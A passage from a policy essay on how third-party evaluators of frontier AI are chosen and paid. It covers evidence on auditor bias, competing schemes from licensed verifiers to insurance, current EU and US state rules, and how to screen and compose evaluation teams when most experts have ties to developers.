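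Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this kind of process "moral seduction". They theorise that conflicts of interest compromise professionals, who often don't realise how compromised they have become. The experiments support the claim about awareness, but they were too short to show what happens to an auditor who serves the same client for years.

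### Experts who choose their clients

Selection can also occur when experts choose their clients. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed American forensic psychologists about the death penalty and asked whose requests they would accept in capital cases. The analysis covered 206 psychologists in places that had the death penalty.

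Most of them, 68%, would work for the prosecution, the defence or the court. Another 9% would work for the defence, or for the defence and the court, but not the prosecution. Nobody would work only for the prosecution. The 9% who refused only the prosecution were the most opposed to the death penalty, averaging 2.0 on a nine-point scale of support, compared with 3.3 for those who would work for anyone. Another 20% refused all capital cases, and they were also more opposed than those who would work for anyone.

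As a result, prosecutors would be choosing from a group more comfortable with executions than the profession as a whole, even if they never asked about anyone's opinions. The survey measured what psychologists said they would do. It did not test whether their attitudes changed their findings, or cover the other part of selection, which is how lawyers choose experts. Neal regards self-selection as adding to the allegiance that Murrie and colleagues found, and an expert could easily be subject to both.

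### Why threats of punishment reach only deliberate shading

| | Does the evaluator know the finding is slanted? | Evidence | Likely response to a threat of punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate shading | Yes | Duflo and colleagues | Strong, if detection is likely |
| Unconscious allegiance | No, or underestimates it | Murrie and colleagues; Moore and colleagues | Weak |
| Selection | No, the view is sincere | Neal, on experts' own choices | Weak |

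An auditor who invents a pollution reading knows the true reading, or knows that nobody took one, and can decide whether the fee is worth the risk. A threat of punishment changes that decision, but the threat must be credible, as Gujarat shows. The regulator there could already withdraw an auditor's certification under the old system, but auditors had little reason to worry about this until someone started repeating their measurements.

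Someone with an unconscious bias makes no such calculation. The advisers who valued the company lost money when they were wrong, much as they would have with a fine, but most of the bias remained. The bonus was only $3, so a large penalty might have made them think harder. Even then, they would have had to guess how much to correct for their bias, and they greatly underestimated it.

Punishing evaluators is even less useful when the bias comes from the developer's choice of evaluator. An evaluator who has always thought a certain danger is exaggerated is giving an honest opinion, and a penalty for that would be hard to justify. If a penalty did deter this evaluator, the developer could hire another who sincerely held the same view, so the remedy is to stop the developer from choosing the evaluator.

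Repeating the measurements has a broader effect than punishment because it can expose an error whatever its cause. A regulator that found an evaluator consistently too lenient could correct the result or stop using that evaluator without proving dishonesty. But this requires a reliable second measurement, and if the developer also chose the re-checkers, they might share the same bias.

### How far the results apply to AI evaluators

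The direct evidence on AI evaluators does not isolate the effect of payment. METR's omissions came from its need for access, not from fees, and *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* names funders but doesn't show whether other funders would have received different findings. To isolate the effect, researchers could give several teams the same model, access and deadline, and randomly tell some that the developer was paying them and others that the money came from a common pool. They would also have to prevent the developer from choosing the teams.

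Until someone does this, the closest comparison depends on the type of evaluation. Running a fixed set of questions and counting the correct answers is fairly similar to measuring pollution. A second team could repeat the test on the same version of the model, so re-checks could deter an evaluator from inventing results. The Gujarat evidence should apply reasonably well to this kind of test, although the amount of cheating will probably differ. The auditors in Gujarat competed to sell cheap reports that the regulator barely read, whereas a well-known AI evaluator has a public reputation to lose. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can help in markets with few auditors, but say that in the United States it has not been enough to keep reporting reliable without regulatory oversight.

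Deciding whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, or whether a worrying answer reveals a real danger, is more like rating a psychopathic trait. The evaluator has room to interpret the evidence, and the question can't be settled by a later measurement. Unconscious allegiance is therefore the greater concern in safety reviews and incident investigations. The forensic experiments don't establish how large its effect would be there, especially because the experts in them worked for one side of an openly adversarial case. AI evaluators might feel less loyalty to the developer if they think of the public as their real client, or more if they have spent weeks in the developer's offices.

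The effect of selection is harder to predict. Developers may choose evaluators who share their view of the risks, and researchers who distrust a company may refuse to work for it, as some psychologists refuse to work for prosecutors. Both would make the reports a developer commissions more lenient. But many safety evaluators already worry about AI, so even those a developer likes best may be more cautious than most AI researchers. If developers had to disclose which evaluators they hired and which they turned down, an appointer could check for selection by comparing the two groups' past findings and published views.

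## Who should appoint and pay AI evaluators

Developers would still choose their own evaluators even if they had to disclose which ones they turned down. Several schemes would give that choice to someone else. They differ in who chooses the evaluator, who pays, who can dismiss the evaluator, and who bears the loss if the finding is wrong.

| Scheme | Who chooses | Who pays | Who can dismiss | Who bears the cost of a wrongly lenient finding |
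|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring by the developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Mostly customers and the public |
| Licensed, competing verifiers | Developer, from a government list | Developer | Developer, or the government by revoking the licence | Mostly the public, though the verifier may lose its licence |
| Assignment | Regulator or lottery | Developer, levy or state | Regulator | Mostly the public, unless the regulator re-checks the work |
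| Pooled industry fund | The fund's managers | Developers jointly | The fund's managers | Mostly the public |
| Government institute | Government | Taxpayers | Government | The public |
| Philanthropy | Donors, though the developer controls access | Donors | Donors, or the developer by ending access | The public |
| Liability insurance | Insurer | Insurer, out of the developer's premiums | Insurer | Insurer, up to the policy's limit |

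An overly severe finding mostly harms the developer, no matter who appoints and pays the evaluator, because the developer may delay or change a product for no good reason.

### Hiring by the developer

A developer can hire an evaluator quickly, knows which skills the work requires, and can share its secrets with a firm it trusts. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, possible buyers and penetration testers (people who attack a company's computers with its permission) under controlled terms. Having the developer hire the evaluator works well for red-teaming, since a developer that wants to fix its vulnerabilities has a reason to choose someone who is good at finding them.

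Letting the developer choose and pay the evaluator works less well for audits, because the developer wants a conclusion it can show to customers and regulators. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits can turn into "rubber stamping" when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they evaluate. They acknowledge that mandatory audits, standard contracts and regulators, which other industries use to manage this risk, partly help. But some commenters to NTIA cautioned that an auditor can satisfy every formal rule on independence and still become "captured" by whoever pays.

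Penalties could make auditors bear more of the cost of their mistakes. ForHumanity, a non-profit that provides AI audits, told NTIA that auditors should be liable for "false assurance of compliance". The Partnership on AI suggests that professional bodies require auditors to carry indemnity insurance once insurers offer enough of it. Penalties would have to be large. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, notes that the accountants for FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of just $745,000.

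### Licensed verifiers competing for business

Fathom, an AI governance non-profit, wants governments to license private evaluators, which it calls independent verification organisations. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the government would set standards for outcomes, and licensed verifiers would compete to check whether AI systems meet them. Developers could join voluntarily, and those whose systems passed would gain a trusted mark and a clearer legal position.

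Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a similar idea in 2023. Scholl explains that their private regulator could impose meaningful penalties on a developer. A verifier in Fathom's version has only one serious sanction, dropping the developer, and using it means losing the developer's fees. Anthropic would be one of the companies buying this oversight, so Clark has a stake in how it works.

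The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* summarises the case for licensed verifiers before arguing against it. Legislators and agencies understand frontier AI less well than the companies that build it, and rules they write in advance will soon be out of date. Private verifiers are closer to the technology, and competition gives them a reason to keep improving their tests.

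Scholl objects that the government had also certified the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks packaged loans together and paid an agency to rate the package. If an employee at one agency thought a package didn't deserve the top rating, the bank could take it to a more compliant competitor. An agency that refused lost business immediately, while the penalties for bad ratings came about a decade later and never threatened the agency's survival. This account is consistent with the finding that agencies' ratings varied with the business they had at stake.

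Fathom replies that the government could revoke a licence when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field". This threat depends on failures coming to light. If a certified chatbot gave thousands of people dangerous medical advice, the government might find out within weeks. But a verifier that overlooked a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe would probably keep its licence for years, and so would its equally careless rivals. The threat would be more convincing if the government retested certified systems instead of waiting for accidents.

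Buyers might also reward strict verifiers. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy work at OpenAI, told Fortune (2026) that big businesses may demand audits of the models they buy. Scholl doubts that all buyers would want strict verifiers, since some might see a lenient one as a sign that the developer focuses on features its customers want. Buyers don't bear all the harm a system can do, so their demand for safety would probably be too low even if they understood the tests perfectly.

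A pilot in Connecticut may eventually provide some evidence. The Institute for Law and AI reports that the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers, whose certification would help a company in court but not fully shield it from liability.

### One developer and three verifiers

Suppose a developer needs 30 audits over the next five years, and three licensed verifiers each charge $1 million per audit. Two are lenient and find a serious fault in 10% of systems, while the third is strict and finds one in 40%. All the faults they find are real. Each fault a verifier finds delays a release, which costs the developer $20 million.

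An audit by a lenient verifier costs the developer $3 million on average, which is the fee plus a 10% chance of losing $20 million to delays. An audit by the strict verifier costs $9 million on average. A developer that only wants to save money would not hire the strict verifier even if the audit were free, because delays would still cost an average of $8 million. The lenient verifiers therefore get 15 audits each and find about three faults in total, while the strict verifier would have found 12. The strict verifier can win back about ten audits, worth $10 million in fees, by becoming as lenient as its rivals.

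Now suppose a regulator picks a verifier at random for each audit. Each verifier gets about ten audits whatever it finds, so the strict one keeps its business and gains nothing by being lenient. It finds about four faults in its ten audits, and the two lenient ones together find about two in their 20. The number of faults found doubles from three to six, but another six go unnoticed because random assignment doesn't make the lenient verifiers stricter.

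If the developer could choose its verifier, it would prefer the strict one only if that verifier's certificate brought in more than $6 million of extra profit per audit. The argument for competing verifiers therefore depends on buyers caring that much about which verifier signed the certificate. The example also assumes that the strict verifier is right. If most of its extra findings were false alarms, the lottery would protect a verifier that delayed safe products.

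### Assignment by a regulator or by lot

Scholl accepts that random assignment was part of the solution people discussed for rating agencies, but objects that it would destroy the competition meant to make verifiers improve their tests. In the example, a verifier that invented a much better test would still get only ten audits.

A regulator could reward verifiers for accuracy instead of popularity with developers, as the Gujarat system did, and remove them from the lottery if they did badly in re-checks. This would work well for repeatable tests, but less well for judgements about safeguards, which a re-check can't settle.

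The small number of evaluators is harder to deal with. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised non-profits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI safety. Apollo, which has about 15 to 20 staff, mostly tests for deception, while SecureBio assesses biological risks, so it would make no sense to choose between them at random. The regulator would need a separate list for each kind of work, and some lists might contain only one evaluator.

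A regulator could choose evaluators and match their skills to the task. However, this would give political appointees much of the power that developers have now, and they might use it as Robert F. Kennedy Jr. did when he removed the members of the federal vaccine advisory committee. When several evaluators on a list are qualified, picking one by lottery limits that power.

### A pooled industry fund

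Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading developer pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. They estimate that each company would pay $10 million to $50 million, roughly what large American companies pay for financial audits. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, who would have to stop working with a developer after a set period. An independent non-profit would run the fund with input from industry and civil society.

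Under this scheme, an evaluator wouldn't lose its income if one developer disliked its report. But developers as a group might still prefer lenient evaluators, and the fund's managers might worry that contributors would leave. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, to set up the fund and provide its initial funding.

A compulsory levy would stop developers from threatening to leave the fund. Brundage and colleagues list a levy among the alternatives to payment by the developer and think that even a small one could support many more auditors. Even with a levy, developers shouldn't be able to appoint a majority of the fund's managers. The fund would also have to tell evaluators that it, not the developer, is their client, since the advisers in Moore and colleagues' experiments favoured their clients even when paid a flat fee.

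### Government institutes

A government institute doesn't need to win contracts from developers, and it can keep testing after a harshly critical report. Brundage and colleagues report that UK AISI has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, though its American counterpart has substantially fewer resources. An institute doesn't have to do everything itself. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) includes government work with contractors and grants to outside organisations among the ways to develop tests.

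Governments have a stake in the results too. They may want their country's AI companies to do well, or may be using the models themselves. Scholl doubts that technical findings can be kept separate from politics, pointing out that vaccines are politically disputed even though they are safe. Government evaluators also mostly depend on developers' voluntary cooperation.

Tests by several governments would reduce the influence of any one government's motives. In July 2025, Singapore, Japan, the UK and others announced a joint evaluation of AI agents. Joint testing would help less if the other governments wanted to embarrass a foreign developer, but they would be unlikely to share its home government's reasons for leniency.

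### Philanthropy

Donors can pay for evaluations that no developer would commission, and the evaluators they fund can criticise a developer without losing a fee. Koivula and Tlaie say philanthropy has filled the gap so far but is unpredictable and insufficient.

Donors may also have conflicts of interest. AVERI, the non-profit institute that Brundage founded to promote independent audits, has received money from Coefficient Giving, Fathom, an AI insurer called the AI Underwriting Company, and current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers. Brundage told Fortune that these employees "know where the bodies are buried" and would love to see more accountability. Their knowledge is a good reason to listen to them, but they may also own shares in the companies they know about. An evaluator can reduce the problem by having many donors and limiting how much each one gives.

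### Insurers risking their own capital

The Institute for Law and AI would prefer to require developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would assess the risk, or hire someone to do it, before setting the premium. An insurer that underestimated the risk would charge too little and have to pay the claims, while one that overestimated it would charge too much and might lose the customer to a rival. A developer could still look for a lenient insurer, but that insurer, unlike the rating agencies, would be risking its own money.

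Insurance has encouraged safety inspections before. After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. Koivula and Tlaie explain that it became the first TÜV, one of the organisations that now inspect products from cars to medical devices. But a boiler explosion is a local accident, and they warn that the systemic and global risks of AI would be much harder to insure.

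Insurers lack data on AI losses. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that they cannot price AI risks properly without knowing how often losses occur and how large they are. A flaw in one widely used model could also harm many customers at the same time, so an insurer couldn't rely on most of them avoiding losses in a given year.

Even an insurer that knew the exact odds might not care enough about a rare disaster. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance each year that a developer's system causes $100 billion of damage, and the policy pays at most $1 billion. An evaluation that removed this risk would prevent an expected $100 million of damage a year, but it would save the insurer only $1 million a year in expected payouts. The insurer could also collect premiums for decades before anything went wrong, much as the rating agencies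 collected fees.

CSIS proposes a federal database of AI incidents and a government backstop for catastrophic losses, modelled on the Price-Anderson system for nuclear accidents. The database would make common losses easier to price, but it would contain few or no catastrophes. The backstop might keep insurers in the market, but they would still have little reason to care about damage above the limit of their coverage. The government could charge developers for the backstop according to their risk, but then it would have to put a price on the risk of a catastrophe.

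Insurance therefore seems promising for frequent, moderate harms but much less so for catastrophes. Brundage and colleagues are more enthusiastic and call insurers "natural principals", or clients, for auditing services. Two of the paper's co-authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which could benefit from such an arrangement. The paper recommends no payment scheme, because there is so little evidence about the alternatives.

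### Matching the scheme to the work

Developers can probably continue to appoint and pay red-teamers whose purpose is to find vulnerabilities for them to fix. Audits that outsiders rely on need more protection. The best-supported arrangement is to assign evaluators from a qualified list, pay them from a compulsory levy, and re-check their work to catch careless evaluators. This is close to the package used in Gujarat, although nobody has tried it on AI developers. For incident investigations, a government could keep a list of investigators ready to start at short notice, so that the developer didn't have to find its own in a crisis. Insurers and donors could pay for second opinions.

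### What current rules require

None of the main texts that govern the choice of AI evaluators adopts this arrangement. In October 2026, only the two voluntary texts were in operation.

| Text | Status in October 2026 | Who chooses the evaluator | An important conflict it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | In operation for companies that signed it | The developer has to find one | The developer may benefit from finding nobody |
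| White House accord | In operation as a voluntary promise | Presumably the developer | The developer may prefer an auditor it already does business with |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Developer | The auditor may hope for next year's contract |
| California SB 813 | Law, with criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Developer, if it wants an audit | Developers can look for the most lenient verifier |
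| California AB 1405 | Law, with registration from 1 January 2029 | Whoever commissions the audit | The auditor may hope for a job with the developer |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House of Representatives | Developer, from licensed verifiers | Developers may look for the most lenient verifier |

Brundage and colleagues explain that developers who sign the EU Code must undergo independent external evaluations, as long as they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that signs is presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. Many developers had signed by January 2026, though Meta and the Chinese companies had not. The exception for a shortage of evaluators resembles the rule of necessity, so it is important that someone other than the developer checks how hard the developer searched.

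The White House accord's promise to use an independent evaluator is voluntary, so a developer faces no legal penalty for interpreting "independent" loosely. For example, it might choose a firm with which it does other business, as Anthropic does with Accenture.

California, New York and Illinois have similar laws on frontier AI, but only Illinois requires an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect in January 2027 and covers frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Auditors must check each year whether these developers comply with the law's safety requirements. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the auditor's pay depend on the result.

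CNHI reported that a Republican senator complained during the debate that he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Legislators then clarified who could do the work, and the final text requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with frontier safety experts.

The law still allows several conflicts of interest. The developer chooses the auditor and can hire a different one the next year. The law doesn't limit how many years the same auditor may stay, or require a cooling-off period for people who move between auditor and developer. Its ban on financial interests applies to the auditing organisation, so it apparently doesn't cover a donor to the auditor who owns shares in the developer. It may not cover individual staff who own shares either, although the audit report must disclose the conflicts of everyone involved.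 The developer publishes the report and may redact it to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. A developer that breaks the rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, but the law sets no penalty for a careless auditor.

California's SB 813 creates a voluntary version of the licensed-verifier scheme. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires a state agency to publish criteria for designating verifiers. A developer may pay its verifier reasonable market rates, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. Each year, the verifier must report any funding changes that bear on its conflicts of interest, and the agency must have a procedure for suspending or removing verifiers whose conflicts impair their independence. But the developer can choose any designated verifier, and engineers from competing AI companies will sit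 on the working groups that advise on the criteria.

An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have given certified developers a presumption in court that they had taken reasonable care (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The governor signed the bill without that presumption on 9 September, although the Institute for Law and AI wrote that the bill had failed. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but does not decide a case. Without the presumption, a lenient certificate is less valuable to a developer, but the developer also has less reason to seek an audit.

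California's AB 1405 has the most detailed rules about individual auditors. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must register before conducting audits connected with compliance with state law. They may not audit their own work, or audit a company if they have an interest or relationship that "would reasonably be expected to impair" their independence. This standard resembles the average-person test for jurors, and the agency could read it to cover a donor's shares or a need for access. Reasonable audit fees alone don't count as a conflict.

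An auditing firm may not assign anyone who, as an employee of the developer in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Auditors may not seek or accept a job with the developer while working on the audit. An earlier draft of the law would have barred them from accepting one for 12 months afterwards, but legislators dropped this, so an auditor could apply the day after finishing. The agency can remove auditors from the register for breaking the rules. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead. The law covers red-teaming and incident investigations only if they are part of a compliance audit.

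The FRONTIER Act, which a bipartisan group introduced in July 2026, would establish licensed verifiers nationwide. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, a federal official would license the verifiers under conflict-of-interest rules, and the most strictly regulated category of developers would start at $5 billion in revenue. The Institute for Law and AI expects that developers would typically choose and pay the verifiers themselves.

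According to BillTrack50, the bill would also override state laws that impose new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting obligations on developers. If Congress passed it before 2028, the Illinois audits might never begin, and protection against lenient verifiers would then depend heavily on how strictly the federal official wrote and enforced the conflict rules.

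## Screening candidates and composing a team when most have ties

An evaluator assigned by a regulator can have the same conflicts of interest as one hired by the developer. Whoever makes the appointment still has to decide which ties exclude a person, which only limit that person's role, and what to do if too few people remain.

### Rules for individuals and firms

Evaluators have written their own standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independent third-party evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, recommends it as a baseline for contracts with developers. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* lists speakers from METR, SecureBio and RAND at the forum's launch. According to Brundage and colleagues, payment under AEF-1 should not depend on the result, and evaluators must disclose potential conflicts, including financial dependence. AEF-1's 26 authors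 include Elizabeth Barnes and Miles Brundage, so some of them run organisations that the standard would bind. They might prefer rules they can already meet, although a standard with no real requirements would do little for their credibility.

In a January 2026 paper, Brundage and colleagues say that individual auditors should have no direct financial stake in the companies they assess. A footnote softens this rule, because many frontier AI experts own shares and excluding all of them could leave too few auditors. The lead auditor still may not own shares in the audited company, but other team members only have to disclose theirs. This exception is risky for anyone who designs tests or interprets results, because the lead auditor will rely on that work. It is easier to accept for someone who only maintains the team's computers.

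The rule also has to deal with indirect holdings, such as a stake in the developer through an index fund. Brundage and colleagues suggest adapting the guidance that accountants already use. A retirement fund spread over hundreds of companies gives its owner the kind of small, shared interest that courts tolerate, but a fund holding ten AI companies does not. A ban that covers only shares in the audited company also misses shares in its rivals, whose price could rise after a severe finding.

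Capping the share of a firm's income that comes from one client limits its financial stake in that client. Brundage and colleagues report that other fields typically consider a firm's independence threatened when one client provides 10% or 15% of its annual fees. They doubt that these thresholds suit frontier AI, which has few developers. A firm that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven clients of equal size to stay within 15%, and ten to stay within 10%.

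A large consulting firm could easily meet either limit, because the fee for an AI audit would be a tiny part of its income. But it might earn far more by advising the developer or selling the developer's products. The income limit should therefore cover everything the firm earns from the developer, and it works best with a restriction on other services. Brundage and colleagues want strict boundaries between auditing and work such as consulting. A firm that designed a developer's safety procedures, for example, would be judging its own work if it later audited them.

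A limit on fees doesn't cover everything an evaluator needs from a developer. METR takes no money from AI companies, so it would pass even though it uses their free tokens. It also earns a small part of its income from a contract to help the European AI Office with methods for assessing loss-of-control risks. That contract gives METR no obvious reason to favour a developer, but it would matter if someone asked METR to judge whether the Office's methods worked.

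Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditing organisations, in either direction. Developers may also want these periods to protect their trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues list them as one way to do this when outsiders work inside a company, presumably because an evaluator could otherwise take what they had learned straight to a rival.

AI changes so quickly that a person's knowledge may be out of date by the time a long cooling-off period ends. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could instead work as subcontractors with a narrow technical task. They acknowledge that a subcontractor might then do all the real work, leaving the lead auditor in charge in name only. They think lead auditors should perhaps have to sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

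Recusal is useful when a conflict affects only one person or one part of the work. A team member whose sister manages the developer's security department could step aside from the security review and still test the model for deception. The recusal has to begin before the team chooses its security tests. Recusal can't solve a conflict the whole firm shares, such as dependence on the developer's fees.

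Finally, an appointer can waive a rule. Brundage and colleagues accept that the small number of experts may require exceptions, but want auditors to justify and prominently disclose them. In a useful waiver, the appointer would name the person's stake, describe the search for someone without it, and state what the person may and may not do. Without waivers, few candidates could meet a strict rule. Kalkar and colleagues describe an Ohio bill that would license verifiers that demonstrate their independence from the AI industry. If Ohio counted any past industry job or free tokens as dependence, it might have very few verifiers to license.

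It helps to collect information about ties before anyone needs an evaluator. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) invited experts to join a standing panel that advises the European AI Office and national authorities on enforcing the AI Act. An appointer with a standing panel can ask about members' shares and jobs in advance, and recruit more people if the panel has too few experts without conflicts in some subject.

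### Whether disclosure is enough

Disclosure excludes nobody, so it is the easiest of these rules to adopt. Brundage and colleagues recommend public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes. Evaluation reports currently often disclose very little about how the evaluators were chosen and paid. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to early 2025 on how fully they explained this, using a scale of 0 to 2. Three reports scored 1 and the other 17 scored 0.

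All three reports that scored 1 came from developers, and every report in the sample from METR, Apollo or UK AISI scored 0. METR, for one, describes its funding on its website, so a 0 doesn't mean that an organisation hid its funding. But someone who reads only the report would have to know to look on the website. Staufer and colleagues also found that only three reports described the evaluators' backgrounds. They suggest that an organisation worried about its staff's privacy could give this information in anonymous, aggregated form.

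Disclosure can also make advice worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* by asking students to estimate the value of coins in several jars, seen only briefly and from a distance. Other students examined the jars closely and advised them. The estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when their estimator was accurate, but others earned more when their estimator guessed high. Only some of the estimators whose advisers had this conflict of interest learned about it.

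On average, advisers without a conflict suggested about $16 per jar, those with an undisclosed conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not enough to make up for the extra exaggeration. Disclosure therefore helped the advisers more than the estimators it was supposed to protect.

Cain and colleagues proposed two explanations. Advisers may feel entitled to exaggerate once they have warned the person they are advising, or they may exaggerate more because they expect that person to discount their advice. Either could affect an AI evaluator. For example, a firm that had disclosed its fees might feel less need to resist a developer's request for a gentler summary.

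Later experiments make disclosure look more useful under some conditions. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, found that advisers who could avoid a conflict of interest were more likely to do so if they would otherwise have to disclose it. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted advice less after an adviser disclosed a conflict but felt more pressure to follow it, perhaps because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure was weaker when the disclosure came from someone else or when people could decide in private.

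These were mostly short experiments in which the advisers had no professional reputation to protect, so the effects may differ in size in AI evaluation. They still suggest a rule should require disclosure early, while the evaluator can still sell shares or turn down a consulting contract. The appointer should publish the register so readers don't have to rely on the evaluator's own account. Disclosure helps less with ties the evaluator can't give up, such as the need for access to unreleased models.

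### Choosing six evaluators from a pool of thirty

Suppose a regulator needs six people to audit a developer's new model, and only 30 people in the country are qualified. Twelve own shares in the developer or a rival. Another eight recently left the developer, and another six work for firms that depend on fees from it. The remaining four have no significant ties.

If the regulator excluded everyone with a tie, it would be two people short. If it ignored the ties and drew six names at random, the team would contain 0.8 unconflicted people on average, with a 39% chance of containing none. The regulator can do better by applying the strictest rules first and making exceptions only at the end.

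| Step | What the regulator does | People still available |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Lists everyone who is qualified | 30 |
| Absolute bar | Removes all 12 shareholders | 18 |
| Discretionary removal | Removes five recent employees and four people from dependent firms | 9 |
| Recorded waivers | Accepts the four people without ties and grants waivers to two of the other five | 6 chosen |

The absolute bar works like implied bias in jury law, so the regulator makes no exceptions. But the regulator can invite candidates who own shares to sell them before the audit begins. If two of them did, and had the right skills, the regulator might not need any waivers. Some may be unable to sell for months, and the regulator would then have to decide whether the audit could wait.

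Discretionary removal works like removal for inferable bias, so the regulator looks at each person's circumstances. Of the eight recent employees, five worked in the department that built the model and still have close friends there. The other three worked on unrelated products. Of the six people from dependent firms, four work for firms that are negotiating new contracts with the developer. The other two work for firms whose contracts have ended and which have agreed to take no more work from the developer for two years. The regulator removes the five who worked in the department and the four whose firms are negotiating contracts, because their ties are the most likely to affect this audit.

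That leaves the four people without ties and five with weaker ones. The regulator now looks at what expertise the team lacks. Suppose none of the four understands the software the developer uses to monitor its AI agents, but two of the three remaining former employees do. The regulator grants those two waivers. They no longer work for the developer, and their jobs there gave them the knowledge the team needs, whereas the people from the dependent firms might still hope to earn fees from the developer after the two years.

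The waivers limit both people to examining the monitoring software. Neither can lead the audit or vote on its overall conclusion, and the published report explains why the regulator chose them. The four people without ties lead the work and make up two-thirds of the team.

The order of the steps matters because a regulator that leaves waivers until last can see how many it needs and which skills would justify them. If it started with waivers, it might choose the most famous expert and then find reasons to treat that person's shares as harmless.

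In a real pool, some shareholders will also be recent employees, and some people will have friendships or strong views that no register records. The four people without ties might also have trained together and share blind spots, which none of these steps would detect.

### Why a bigger team doesn't remove a shared stake

Larger teams are usually more accurate because individual mistakes partly cancel out, but mistakes that everyone makes don't cancel. Suppose each member of a team estimates the percentage of attacks that get past a model's safeguards, and the team reports the average. Each estimate's error is the sum of a bias, b, which is the same for every member, and an error that varies between members and has variance s². The correlation between any two members' varying errors is r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

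For a team of n people, the expected squared error of the average is

b² + s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

The formula comes from adding up the errors. If the errors were unrelated, averaging n estimates would reduce the variance to s²/n. When they are correlated, each pair of members adds some error that doesn't cancel out, and larger teams have more pairs. As n grows, the last term approaches zero, but b² and s²r remain.

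Suppose there is no shared bias, s² is 100 and r is 0.4. One evaluator has an expected squared error of 100, which is a typical error of 10 percentage points. Five evaluators have an expected squared error of 52, or about 7.2 points. No team, however large, can get below 40, or about 6.3 points. A shared bias of 6 points would add 36 to each expected squared error, raising it to 88 for the team of five.

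Choosing people who make different mistakes can therefore be better than choosing more people. Two evaluators with unrelated errors would have an expected squared error of 50, slightly better than the team of five. Three evaluators whose errors had a correlation of 0.1 would reach 40, which the more similar evaluators could approach only with a very large team.

Statisticians express the same result as an effective team size, n/(1 + (n − 1)r). In the example, the five evaluators are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies this formula to AI auditors, but the arithmetic is the same for people.

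A shared stake could increase either the evaluators' shared bias (b) or the correlation between their errors (r). If all five evaluators hope for more work from the developer, they may all underestimate the failures. If they all rely on the same test because one donor paid for its development, a flaw in that test will make their errors more similar. The flaw could push their estimates up or down, so nobody would know in advance how to correct them.

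Errors can also be correlated without any conflict of interest. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program to the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their faults were unrelated. According to later theories, this happened because some inputs are hard for everyone. Some AI behaviour will probably also be hard for every evaluator to detect, even if their employers and donors have nothing in common.

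An appointer can't measure b and r for a new team, but it can look at how evaluators did in past re-checks and whether they missed the same things. Agreement between their findings doesn't establish a high r, since they may have agreed because they were right. Without a record of past mistakes, the appointer has to use rougher evidence, such as whether the candidates share an employer, a donor or a set of tests.

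### Teams with opposed interests

An appointer who can't find neutral people might choose people whose interests conflict with one another. Similarly, from the fourteenth century until 1870, English law often let a foreigner involved in a trial ask for a jury that was half English and half foreign, known as a jury *de medietate linguae*. The foreign jurors didn't have to come from that person's country. Their presence offered some protection against local prejudice, particularly for foreign merchants in disputes with English ones.

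Members of the half-foreign jury had to agree on a verdict, so the English half could not outvote the foreign half. An AI audit team that decides by majority offers much less protection. If four members are close to the developer and two are its critics, the critics can make the discussion more balanced but can't stop a lenient conclusion.

Even when a team does average its members' views, opposed biases cancel only if they are equally strong. Suppose attacks get past a model's safeguards 20% of the time. An evaluator who wants more work from the developer reports 10%, while one who has long criticised it reports 22%. The average, 16%, is closer to the truth than the first evaluator's figure but further from it than the critic's. A reader who took the average as the true rate would have no way to tell whether it was too high or too low.

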